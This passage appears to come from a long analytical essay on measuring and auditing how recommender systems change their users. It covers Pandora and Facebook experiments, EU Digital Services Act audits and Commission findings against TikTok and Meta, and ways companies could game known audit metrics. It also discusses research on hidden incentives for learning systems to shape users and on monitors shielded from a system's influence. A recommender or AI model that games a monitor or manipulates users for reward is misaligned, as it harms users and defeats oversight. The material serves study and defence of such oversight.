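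Pandora never returned the groups to a common number of adverts before measuring them, so its experiment has no post-period. Listeners' response more than tripled while the difference in adverts stayed fairly steady, which is good evidence that the listeners changed, but a month of identical advertising at the end would have shown whether the people who drifted away came back. Reiley (2018), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising*, registered the trial two years after it finished, so the registration could not stop the researchers from choosing a flattering analysis. They had little room to choose one, however, because the results for nine groups of 1.8 million people fell close to a straight line.

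*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took over a year to settle, but the effect on paid subscriptions settled in under six months. How long a test needs to run therefore depends on the outcome being measured as well as the service.

The direction of the effect can also vary. Stanford's business school describes an experiment with nearly 3 million users of a search engine, half of whom saw fewer prominent adverts for two months. According to Goli and colleagues' summary, more prominent advertising increased use of the search engine, possibly because the adverts were informative.

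Few companies will wait 21 months for an answer, and short-term measures can mislead. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, published by Microsoft, gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first because they haven't found what they wanted, and only later give up. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a simple check, used in many Microsoft experiments, for whether the effect on users shifts with the time since they first encountered the change. If it does, the analysts usually recommend a longer test.

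### Why a feed is harder than a page of adverts

The post-period works only if both groups get the same thing. On a personalised service, switching everyone back to version A does not ensure that, because the recommender has spent months learning from what each person in the treatment group did on B.

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how misleading this can be. In spring 2022 the platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it boosted these clips in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and switched the boost off for each user once a clip had appeared. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 controls. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and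 total use by 2.18%. For a typical user, who spends 1.8 hours a day on the platform, the rise in total use would be about two minutes a day. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign, although both groups were back under the same ranking rules.

By Google's reasoning, those weeks were a post-period, so the difference lay in the users. Luo and colleagues argue that it lay mainly in the recommender. On their account, some viewers already liked celebrity videos, but the system had never detected this because it had rarely shown them any. When they responded to the sleep reminders, the system updated its estimate of their tastes and served them more celebrity content. This is plausible, since one clip of under 30 seconds is unlikely to have changed anyone's tastes for weeks. The rise in late-night use is also surprisingly large for a single clip, and it would be worth testing whether the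 result replicates on another platform.

The daily comparison with newcomers has the same weakness, because B has adapted to the people who have used it for months but not to those who arrived today. Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* that personalisation biases the comparison, and propose experiments that also vary what the personalisation system has learned.

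For a feed, a simpler remedy is to stop the recommender from choosing items for a short period. At the end of the exposure, the operator shows both groups the same 30 videos in the same order and records ratings, clicks and viewing time. The videos should be new to everyone, because the exposed group may otherwise respond to familiarity. They should cover subjects that neither version favours, since exposure could reduce an existing interest, such as gardening, as well as create a new one, such as gambling. Showing the videos as one block also helps prevent the surrounding personalised videos from affecting the responses.

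*SimUSER* (2025) contains a simulated version of this test. Its software agents, which use language models to imitate film viewers, browsed a catalogue of only action and horror films, and 50 of them then rated 500 randomly selected films. They tended to give higher ratings to action and horror, particularly after browsing more than 20 pages. This shows that the measurement can detect such a shift, but because the agents are not people, it doesn't show that the shift occurs in real viewers.

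Most experiments with real users have not taken this step. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a test in which the furniture retailer Wayfair showed 5% of its customers a list of popular products and gave the other 95% its recommender, and the recommender increased searches and clicks. Spotify ran a similar test on podcasts with about 900,000 subscribers in 17 countries, giving one group personalised suggestions and the other the most popular shows. Holdout groups like these measure the total effect of a recommender, but not how much of it is a change in the customers. The experiments on political opinion, such as the seven-week study of X, come closer because they put the same survey questions to both groups. But those questions are about policies and politicians, not what people would now choose to watch.

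### When the averages match

Google's team measured learning for whole groups, not individual users. That is enough if everyone changes in the same direction, as people who tire of adverts largely do. But a feed can change people in opposite directions, which may leave the average unchanged.

Suppose a service keeps 1,000 people on an old feed and 1,000 on a new one for six months. It then shows all of them the same short film about a farmer who has closed a footpath, and asks them to rate it from 1 to 5.

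| Rating | Old feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 8% |
| 3 | 50% | 4% |
| 4 | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 40% |
| **Average** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

Half the viewers on the old feed have no strong opinion of the film, while four in five on the new feed either love it or hate it. The average opinion is the same on both feeds, so a dashboard that shows only averages would show no change.

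The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare whole distributions, adds up each group's shares from the bottom of the scale and finds the largest gap between the two totals. Here 5% of the old group and 40% of the new group gave a 1, a gap of 35 percentage points. If the feeds had no effect, groups of this size would show a gap of more than about 6 points at most one time in 20. The spread of the ratings (their standard deviation) also doubles, from 0.9 to 1.8.

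Even this can miss a split if analysts look at one video at a time. Suppose a second film takes the walkers' side, and half the people in each group like each film. In the old group the two opinions are unrelated, so a quarter of people like both films, a quarter like neither, and the rest like just one. In the new group everybody likes exactly one. Each film gets the same ratings in both groups, so the operator has to compare each person's answers across films to see that nobody in the new group likes both. Similarly, an average click rate of 10% can mean that everyone clicks on one video in ten, or that half the users click on one in five and the others on none.

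Collecting ratings before the exposure would also help, because the operator could then see whose ratings changed. Thirty videos form 435 pairs, so the operator should decide beforehand which comparisons count.

### People who leave, friends who stay

Losing users can distort a comparison of ratings, just as it distorts a survey average. Pandora could record zero hours for a listener who left, but there is no equivalent value for a missing opinion of a film.

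The operator can at least work out how much of a difference departures could explain. In the footpath example, because people were assigned at random, about 50 of the 1,000 on the new feed would have rated the film 1 at the start. If 100 of the other 950 left and nobody changed their rating, the share giving a 1 would rise from 5% to 5.6%. For departures alone to produce the shares in the table, 875 of the 950 would have to leave.

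Friends also distort the comparison on a social network, because people in the holdout group still read what their friends on the new feed write. If the new feed makes those friends angrier, some of the anger reaches the holdout group. If the holdout group picks up 30% of the effect this way, the experiment will show only 70% of the true figure. Assigning whole circles of friends to the same version reduces this spillover but makes the result less precise. It doesn't correct for publishers and politicians who change what they post to suit the new ranking, as they did at Facebook, because everyone sees those posts.

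Once both groups are on the same feed, the exposed users begin to adapt to it, so the first days of a post-period give the best estimate of how much those users had changed. Later measurements show how quickly the change wears off. Measuring changes that take years to appear requires a holdout group that lasts for years, and the operator has to maintain an ageing version of its software for that group, which shrinks as people close their accounts.

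Such experiments also raise an ethical problem, because some users have to stay on the version that may be worse. Pandora's most heavily loaded group heard 38% more adverts than the control group for 21 months, which is annoying but does little harm. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* notes the much stronger reaction to a 2014 study in which Facebook manipulated the emotional tone of people's feeds to see whether their moods would follow. Exposing people for six months to a feed suspected of dividing them would be harder to justify than either. If the feed is already live, however, people are being exposed to it anyway, and the experiment only changes what happens to those it keeps off the feed.

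## Outside audits and audits whose questions vary

Only the operator of a service can run most of the experiments described so far, and the operator decides which results to publish. Regulators can instead require audits by outsiders. The European Union's Digital Services Act does this for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and four of its articles matter most for recommenders:

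- *Article 34* requires each service to assess, every year, the risks that its design creates. These include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and the service must consider the part its recommender plays.
- *Article 35* requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- *Article 37* requires the service to pay for an independent audit every year.
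- *Article 40* gives researchers access to data. Since October 2025, researchers whom a national regulator has approved have been able to request internal data for studies of these risks.

### What the first audits concluded

Nineteen companies published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reviewed most of them and found them repetitive and unambitious. On the duties to assess and reduce risk, the auditors of four large services reported the following:

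| Service | Auditor | Articles 34 and 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | No conclusion, because the European Commission was investigating |
| TikTok | KPMG | No conclusion, for the same reason |
| YouTube | EY | Reviewed how YouTube scored its own risks |
| X | FTI Consulting | Saw no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments |

EY argued that it could not form an opinion on Facebook because the Commission might find contrary evidence. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that allows auditors to skip an article for this reason, and FTI audited X while the Commission was investigating it too. The omission left Facebook and TikTok without an audit of the duties most relevant to their users' wellbeing.

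The auditors said even less about how recommenders behave. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements elsewhere. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documentation, and confirmed that the main factors in its recommendations matched YouTube's public description. This is a useful check on whether YouTube describes its recommender honestly, but an accurately described recommender can still harm people.

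The measures often came from the companies. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* reports Ernst & Young's observation that Facebook had to supplement many of its obligations with its own definitions and benchmarks. For example, the law requires a "timely" decision on certain complaints, and Facebook defines "timely" as 72 hours. Somebody has to turn vague legal terms into numbers, and publishing the numbers lets others object to them, but a company has little need to game a benchmark it chose itself.

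For wellbeing, companies tended to count their safeguards instead of measuring what the safeguards achieved. YouTube's risk assessment and audit mention its screen-time tools, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that the assessment does not describe whether they reduce behavioural addiction. TikTok's 2025 assessment has the same gap. TikTok says it uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing people a run of similar videos that are harmless on their own but may be harmful in quantity. It rates the combined remaining risk from such videos, long sessions and social comparison as "medium". Its evidence includes the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that dispersion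 deals with videos that break no rule. The number of removals therefore can't show whether teenagers are still shown several videos in a row about feeling worthless.

Later rounds seem to have changed little. According to KPMG, negative opinions in the 2024/2025 audits were most common on content moderation, especially complaint handling, while the Commission's requests for information concentrated on risk assessment and then on recommenders. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive development in the companies' second set of risk reports, though it covered only elections and public debate.

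One reason may be that accounting firms do most of the audits. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces their methods to financial auditing, where an auditor confirms that a control exists and works on the day of the inspection. A ledger that adds up today will probably add up tomorrow, but a recommender changes as it learns from its users, and the users change too. One inspection therefore cannot detect user shaping, however careful the auditor is.

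The company also chooses and pays its auditor. X has since replaced FTI, whose report was the most critical of the four. X may have had other reasons for the change, but it could still discourage auditors that hope to be rehired from criticizing the company.

### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission's own investigators have gone further than the auditors. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also judged TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with TikTok's own test of its 60-minute prompt. At the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026*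 (2026), a spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok.

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

In July the Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook. It said Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommenders less dependent on engagement (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Meta disagreed and pointed to its Teen Accounts (Moon, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*, 2026). Some lawyers also have doubts. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal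 basis "contestable" and says the decision is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

In November, a second set of findings against TikTok concerned the recommender directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which people who linger on videos about sadness, isolation or body image are shown more and more of them. The Commission believes that TikTok's diversity measures do not reduce this repetition enough, and that its algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to the "not interested" button. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* lists the changes the Commission wants, which include relying more on users' stated preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal, and testing the algorithm regularly.

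Dittmer (2026) notes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that two Amnesty International studies had already documented the same pattern for children who engage with videos about mental health. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that they distorted how the platform works and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

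All these findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and respond. If the final decision goes against them, the Commission could fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Meta's fine could exceed €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. By about the start of December 2026, Meta had settled a separate case about how users report illegal posts, but the case on addictive design was still open.

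The Commission's indicators are closer to wellbeing than a count of removed videos is, but they don't establish cause. A teenager who watches TikTok at one in the morning might otherwise be watching something else. To learn how much night-time use is due to autoplay, the Commission would need an experiment that turns autoplay off for some users, which it could ask TikTok to run.

### A study of an unusual Facebook

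Outsiders may measure a system that differs from the usual one even when the company cooperates with them. Whether this happened is the main dispute about the largest academic experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which researchers ran with Meta around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the papers' content. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, still called the arrangement "independence by permission", because the academics depended on Meta for access and for knowledge of its systems.

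*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who agreed to take part. For three months from late September 2020, a random group on each service saw posts in chronological order while the rest kept the normal algorithm. The participants were already heavier users than most before the study. During it, Facebook participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the service than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so switching to the chronological feed reduced their time by about a fifth.

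The chronological feed contained fewer uncivil posts on Facebook but more political posts. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. None of this produced a detectable change in polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes the researchers measured.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that the study did not test Facebook's usual algorithm, although many readers took its result on untrustworthy sources as good news about that algorithm. Around the election, Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking, known as "break glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data on the links Americans saw on Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to misinformation fell by about 24% after the changes. The comparison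 group was therefore seeing less misinformation than usual.

The original paper's comparison is still valid for the weeks in which it took place, because participants were randomly assigned to feeds. Guess and colleagues also cautioned that the election was a particular setting. The 24% figure has a weakness too, because it compares two periods, and what people post changes after an election even if the ranking doesn't.

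Suppose people saw 100 untrustworthy items with the algorithm and 168 with the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of the untrustworthy items the usual algorithm would have shown, that algorithm would have shown 100 / 0.76, or about 132. The chronological feed would still contain more, but by 27% instead of 68%. This is only a rough guide because the two estimates come from different data, but the criticism seems to weaken the favourable result without reversing it.

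The critique is less informative about polarisation. The emergency changes might have hidden an effect that the algorithm has in ordinary months by making the two feeds more alike, but Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes.

Concern about the election is enough to explain why Meta cleaned up its feed, without supposing that it wanted to impress the researchers. But a company that knows the date of its annual inspection could clean up its feed to impress the auditors. Auditors could guard against this by requiring a dated record of every ranking change and by measuring the same things on random days throughout the year. Vetted researchers could ask for the same record under Article 40.

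### Why effort moves to what is measured

Keeping audit dates secret doesn't help if the company knows exactly what the auditor will measure. Suppose the Commission adopted minors' use after midnight as its test of compulsive design. TikTok could lower that figure by sending its last notification at 11 p.m. instead of 1 a.m., and teenagers might watch just as much overall.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard economic account of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do two things but can measure only one of them. Teachers, for instance, should raise test scores and also encourage curiosity, which no test captures. Rewarding the scores makes teachers work harder on them, but the time comes partly from everything else. In the simplest version of the model, the best reward for each unit of measured work is

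b = (B₁ − s · B₂) / (1 + N)

B₁ is the value of measured work and B₂ the value of unmeasured work. Each extra unit of measured work displaces s units of unmeasured work, and N grows with the noise in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk. If both kinds of work are worth 1 and N is 0.25, the best reward is 0.56 when s is 0.3, but only 0.08 when s is 0.9. When s reaches 1, the employer should pay only a flat salary. Similarly, if raising a single wellbeing score takes attention away from the harms it leaves out, a regulator's heavy penalties for a low score may do more damage than light ones.

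Another option is to keep the worker uncertain about the measure, which Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyse in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. In their model, the worker has two tasks that both affect pay, and only the worker knows which is easier for them. If the pay formula is public, the worker concentrates on the easier task. The employer can instead announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, without saying which one will apply. A worker who neglects one task then risks very low pay, so a cautious worker divides their effort more evenly.

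The secrecy costs the employer money, because workers want compensation for uncertain pay. Ederer and colleagues find that it is more likely to be worth the cost when the employer badly needs both tasks done, when the worker only weakly prefers one task to the other, when the worker strongly dislikes risk, and when errors in measuring performance are small or closely correlated across the tasks.

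The condition about risk is a problem for audits of large companies. Someone who cares only about average pay will still put all their effort into the easy task, since the two formulas average out to the same reward for each task. When the penalty is an ordinary fine, a company worth hundreds of billions also cares about little beyond the average. For such a company, varying the question has to work by making it cheaper to improve the service than to prepare for every question.

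### Five metrics and a budget of ten

Suppose an auditor might use any of five metrics, and the company can spend up to 10 units of effort on the audit. Preparing for one metric takes 4 units and, like the earlier notification, doesn't help with the others. If the company knows the metric in advance, it spends 4 units and passes.

If the auditor draws the metric at random after the company has prepared, the company can afford to prepare for two of the five metrics, at a cost of 8, and has a 40% chance of passing. If the auditor draws two metrics and requires a pass on both, the chance falls to 10%, because the company has prepared for only one of the ten possible pairs.

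A lower pass rate helps users only if the company responds by improving its service. Suppose a thorough redesign of the feed would pass all five metrics and require 9 units of effort. The company chooses the option that minimises its effort plus the expected penalty, measured in the same units.

| Penalty for failing | Metric known in advance | Metric drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Does nothing | Does nothing |
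| 6 | Prepares for that metric | Does nothing |
| 15 | Prepares for that metric | Redesigns the feed |

With a penalty of 15, preparing for two random metrics has an expected cost of 17 (8 plus a 60% chance of losing 15). Doing nothing costs 15 and the redesign costs 9, so the random draw achieves what the auditor wanted.

With a penalty of 6, drawing the metric at random backfires. The company would have spent 4 to pass a known metric, and its preparations might have helped users a little. When the metric is random, preparing for one costs 4 and leaves an 80% chance of losing 6, for an expected total of 8.8, so the company does nothing and accepts the penalty. The draw also works only if the company can afford the redesign. If the redesign cost 12, more than the company's budget, the company would do nothing even with a penalty of 15, and it would keep failing the audit.

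Another problem is that one trick can improve several correlated metrics at once. Suppose one trick improves three of the five metrics, all survey questions, and a second trick improves the other two, both measures of night-time use. The five metrics then work as only two, so the company can pass every possible audit for 8, which is less than the redesign costs.

User shaping alone can produce this correlation, because a feed that makes people like its content more will probably raise their scores on every satisfaction question. The list therefore also needs outcomes that don't depend on viewers' tastes, such as sleep or knowledge of the news.

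The Digital Services Act is closer to the low-penalty case than its 6% maximum fine suggests. A company that gets a poor audit has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. Fines follow only from the Commission's own proceedings. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024. A company indifferent to risk would treat a 1% chance of a €12 billion fine the same as a certain fine of €120 million.

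### Auditing what a feed could teach someone

A varied audit still needs good questions to draw from. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes starting from specific risk scenarios, each a concrete description of a harm the recommender might cause. Solarova and colleagues would have auditors simulate users and record how the system responds. They cite a study in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything, which is one reason not to rely on a company's own account. Simulated users have drawbacks too, since small choices, such as session length, can change the conclusion.

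In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2021), Sarah Cen and Devavrat Shah propose comparing the resulting feeds by what a reader could learn from them, and therefore by how they might affect the reader's decisions. The regulator first names pairs of users who should get similar feeds in some respect. For example, it might say that a person's politics should not affect what they learn about a vaccine. The auditor, who doesn't need access to the code, then submits both profiles, collects both feeds and checks whether a reader would form different beliefs from them.

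Readers differ in how much a feed affects them, so Cen and Shah base their test on an imaginary, extremely impressionable reader who draws as much information from the feed as is statistically possible. If even this reader would not reach clearly different conclusions from the two feeds, the audit finds no violation.

In a simple case, the auditor checks only whether posts favour the vaccine. Suppose 60 of 100 posts in one profile's feed favour it, and 45 of 100 in the other's. If the recommender treated both profiles alike, two samples of this size would differ by more than about 14 percentage points only one time in 20. The 15-point gap therefore counts as a violation, while a 10-point gap would pass. The auditor could change the profiles and subjects from year to year and still apply the same principle.

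Cen and Shah also find that such a rule need not hurt the platform much if it has varied content to choose from, because a reader would learn the same thing about the vaccine from many different feeds. The platform can then pick the most engaging of those feeds, as it could under a diversity quota.

The test can't detect a feed that misleads everyone equally, since it only compares one profile with another. It also measures what a model reader could infer, which may differ from what people take in. It examines the feed, x, and estimates what the feed might do to users, p, without surveying anyone. That makes it quick enough to run before a new ranking has changed people, but its predictions would still need to be checked with real users.

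### Why random questions are hard to beat

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies whether an auditor can choose questions that a company couldn't fake the answers to. In its setup, the company answers the questions and can then switch to any other model that would have given the same answers. The audit resists manipulation if all such models would have nearly the same score on the property being audited, such as treating men and women alike.

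This works if the company's possible models are simple. If a lender can only use a single income threshold, for instance, a few well-chosen applications will locate it, and the auditor then knows how the lender treats everyone. But Godinot, Tredan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions does better than picking them at random. Such a model can behave perfectly on every case the auditor tries and arbitrarily on all the others, so the answers to well-chosen questions reveal nothing about the rest.

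The result probably applies to modern recommenders because they are very flexible, although Godinot and colleagues studied measures of fairness, not wellbeing. Suppose a recommender shows harmful runs of videos in 10% of teenagers' sessions. If the auditor publishes 1,000 test cases beforehand, the company can fix them and score zero. If the auditor draws 1,000 real sessions at random afterwards, the estimate will usually fall between 8% and 12%, and the company can lower it only by improving sessions in general. A complete log of past sessions also prevents the company from switching models once it knows the sample.

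### Fair notice, comparison and disclosure

Unpredictable audits conflict with the principle that people should know the rules before being punished for breaking them. A company could reasonably object to a fine for failing a test it had never heard of, and the dispute over the legal basis of the Meta findings shows how soon such objections arise.

The regulator can meet much of this objection by publishing the standard and keeping only the specific measurement secret, as the police do when they post a speed limit but don't announce where they will check it. It might publish a rule that a teenager's feed must not fill with dieting videos because they lingered on a few, and a long list of possible tests with the odds that each will be used. Everyone would then know what the law required and how an auditor might check compliance. Publishing the list lets the company prepare, so the list has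 to be long and varied enough that good design costs the company less than preparing for every test.

Varying the tests also makes it harder to compare one year with the next. If the average answer rises from 3.4 to 3.7 but the questions have changed, the new questions may just be easier. To keep results comparable, large educational tests repeat some questions and replace others, and an auditor could do the same. The auditor could measure the trend with the repeated questions and use the new ones to check whether it is real. If scores rise by 0.4 on the questions a company has seen before and not at all on comparable new ones, the company has probably learned to raise scores on the familiar questions without improving what they are meant to measure.

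Something like this happened in Kentucky in the 1990s, when the state rewarded schools for their results on a new state test. In a RAND study of the test's validity, Koretz and Barron (1998) found that Kentucky pupils' gains on it were several times as large as their gains on a national mathematics test that carried no rewards. The two tests covered somewhat different material, but the difference was too small to easily explain the gap.

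Disclosure is the hardest of the three to reconcile with surprise. The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish their audit reports, and outsiders such as Holznagel could criticise the first round only because they could read how the auditors had worked. An auditor who kept the questions secret permanently would be asking the public to trust results that nobody could check. If the auditor instead published each question after retiring it, critics could examine it a year or two late. The regulator could also deposit a sealed copy of the questions with a court before the audit, to prove afterwards that it had not picked them to suit the result.

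None of this works if the company learns the questions in advance. At present the auditor would have to keep them from its own client, because the company hires the auditor, negotiates the terms and supplies many of the definitions. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors among the alternatives that have received little attention. The Commission could make a smaller change by drawing the questions itself and giving them to the auditor on the day the work begins.

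## Monitors the system cannot observe or gain by influencing

Keeping audit questions secret stops a company from preparing for them. Designers can also try to protect a monitor from the recommender itself. People often call such a monitor "hidden" or "unobserved", but these words can refer to three protections, and a monitor can have one without the others.

### Three kinds of protection

Suppose an operator asks a sample of users every month how well they have been sleeping. The operator could protect this survey in any of these ways:

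- *The system does not receive the answers.* The recommender has no access to them when it chooses items.
- *The answers do not affect its rewards.* The operator uses them neither in training nor to choose between versions.
- *The system has no incentive to influence the people surveyed.* Nothing that earns it reward would increase if their sleep, tastes or habits changed.

A recommendation affects a survey score by changing the user's state, meaning their tastes, beliefs, habits and health. That state affects how the user responds, and the operator turns the responses into a score. Dean and colleagues use the same structure in their model of a bored viewer. The user's survey answers go to the monitor, while their clicks and viewing time go into the recommender's reward.

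The first two protections cut the links between the survey and the recommender, but not the link from the user's state to viewing time. If tired people find it harder to stop watching, a recommender trained over months to maximise viewing time can gain by keeping them up late, even if nobody runs a survey. The survey would probably detect this harm, which is a good reason to protect it, but protecting it doesn't prevent the harm.

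*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws such chains as diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram alone shows which things a system could have an incentive to observe and which it could have an incentive to control. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For a recommender rewarded for engagement over time, such a path almost always runs through users' tastes.

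### When selection rewards what training does not

A myopic recommender, which learns only from the next response, should have no incentive to change its users, because any benefit would come later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show how this protection can fail in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "hidden" if a program behaves as though it did not exist, and "revealed" if the program would learn to act on it given enough capacity and experience. An operator can reveal a hidden incentive without changing the reward, by adding a step that selects between programs.

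Krueger and colleagues used a method called population-based training. Many copies of a program learn in parallel, and at regular intervals copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. One of their tests is a game that a program plays against its own past. In each round it either takes a small gain or makes an investment that benefits its next round:

| | Takes now | Invests now |
|---|---|---|
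| Took last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Invested last round | 0.5 | 0 |

In any round, taking earns half a point more than investing, but investing adds a point to the next round. A program that always invests therefore averages 0 points per round, compared with −0.5 for one that always takes. Investing represents user shaping because it gives up a click today for a more profitable user tomorrow.

The researchers trained the programs to optimize only for the current round, so the programs should all have learned to take. They almost always did without selection, but often learned to invest when there was selection among a large population.

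One reason is that selection can count results over a longer period than training does. But programs learned to invest even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that programs investing now probably also invested in the previous round, so they look successful because of that earlier investment. A standard learning method with no selection made a similar mistake in 10 of 30 runs, although only from specially chosen starting conditions. An operator that describes its recommender as myopic should therefore test whether it behaves that way.

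Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each visitor would click on. Each recommendation made that type of user more interested in the article's topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. The researchers trained twenty such networks, each with its own copy of the user population, and every ten steps they replaced the networks that predicted clicks least accurately with copies of the most accurate ones.

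Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of visitors change faster. In most runs a single type of user dominated the service after a few hundred steps.

Better predictions should cause some extra drift, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks that were equally accurate. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with selection had changed their users more, and below that they had changed them less. This supports the claim that selection favoured networks that made their users more predictable. However, the researchers had written the rule that users' interests shift, and the pattern held only when the mix of visitors changed faster than their tastes.

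A company that runs A/B tests and keeps the winner is also selecting between programs, but more slowly. The simulation shows that the effect can occur without the operator intending it, though not how strong it would be in A/B testing.

### Swapping learners between populations

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every step. When a program invests in its users, another program gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours investing. In the simple tests this nearly eliminated investing, although with ten programs and selection after every round, the programs still invested up to 20% of the time.

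Swapping failed in the news simulation. When the researchers combined it with selection, users changed about as fast and as much as before. Without selection, swapping mainly slowed the networks' learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this environment because the user populations become increasingly different, so the best recommendations for one become wrong for the next.

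A real operator could try something similar by rotating its test versions between groups of users every day, so that no version benefited from habits it had created. But a version that taught people something useful wouldn't benefit from that either. The operator would also miss slow effects like those that led Google to show fewer adverts.

### Rewards that leave out changes in users

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing how the operator calculates the reward. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A path-specific objective counts every effect of an action on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part. The designer calculates it using the state the delicate part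 would have been in if the system had taken some default action.

In a small example, a software agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets 1 point for taking a long path and would get 10 for a short one, but someone is standing in the short path, and the agent can push that person into the river. The person's position is the delicate part.

| Plan | Ordinary reward | Reward as if the person were still on the path |
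|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Push, then take the short path | 10 | 0 |

The ordinary reward favours pushing. The path-specific one favours the long path, because the short path would have been blocked if the agent had not pushed anyone. The agent can still respond to events it did not plan. If it makes a random move one time in ten, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident, and then takes the short path. It averages 1.43 points as a result. (The example ignores any duty to pull the person out.)

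The same calculation favors the calm feed over the outrage feed in the earlier example. If the operator leaves out the change in users' tastes, the outrage feed's rating falls from 3.9 to 2.4, well below the calm feed's 3.8. Carroll and colleagues used similar calculations to penalize unsafe shifts, but they added the penalty to the ordinary engagement score, which still rewarded changes in users. A path-specific objective replaces that score.

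### What the operator would have to know

The calculation for the two feeds is easy only because the example specifies how each type of user rates each feed. A real operator would need to know which of a feed's effects occur because it changes people's tastes. Someone may visit more often because the recommendations have improved or because visiting has become a habit, and the logs would look the same in both cases. The operator would also need to know how tastes would have developed under the default feed, and how people with those tastes would have responded to the new feed.

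An experiment can supply this for a single step, for example by briefly showing the outrage feed to the holdout group. But nobody can watch the outrage feed for six months and still have the tastes of someone who spent those months on the calm feed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments in their setting cannot identify path-specific effects beyond one step, so the operator has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

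They suggest three ways to fill in the missing tastes. The most principled is to simulate what would have happened under a default policy that the designer trusts. A designer who can't do that can assume a rule for how tastes change on their own, or keep them fixed at a recorded starting point. Fixed tastes are the easiest to implement but have the same drawbacks as the initial-preference baseline.

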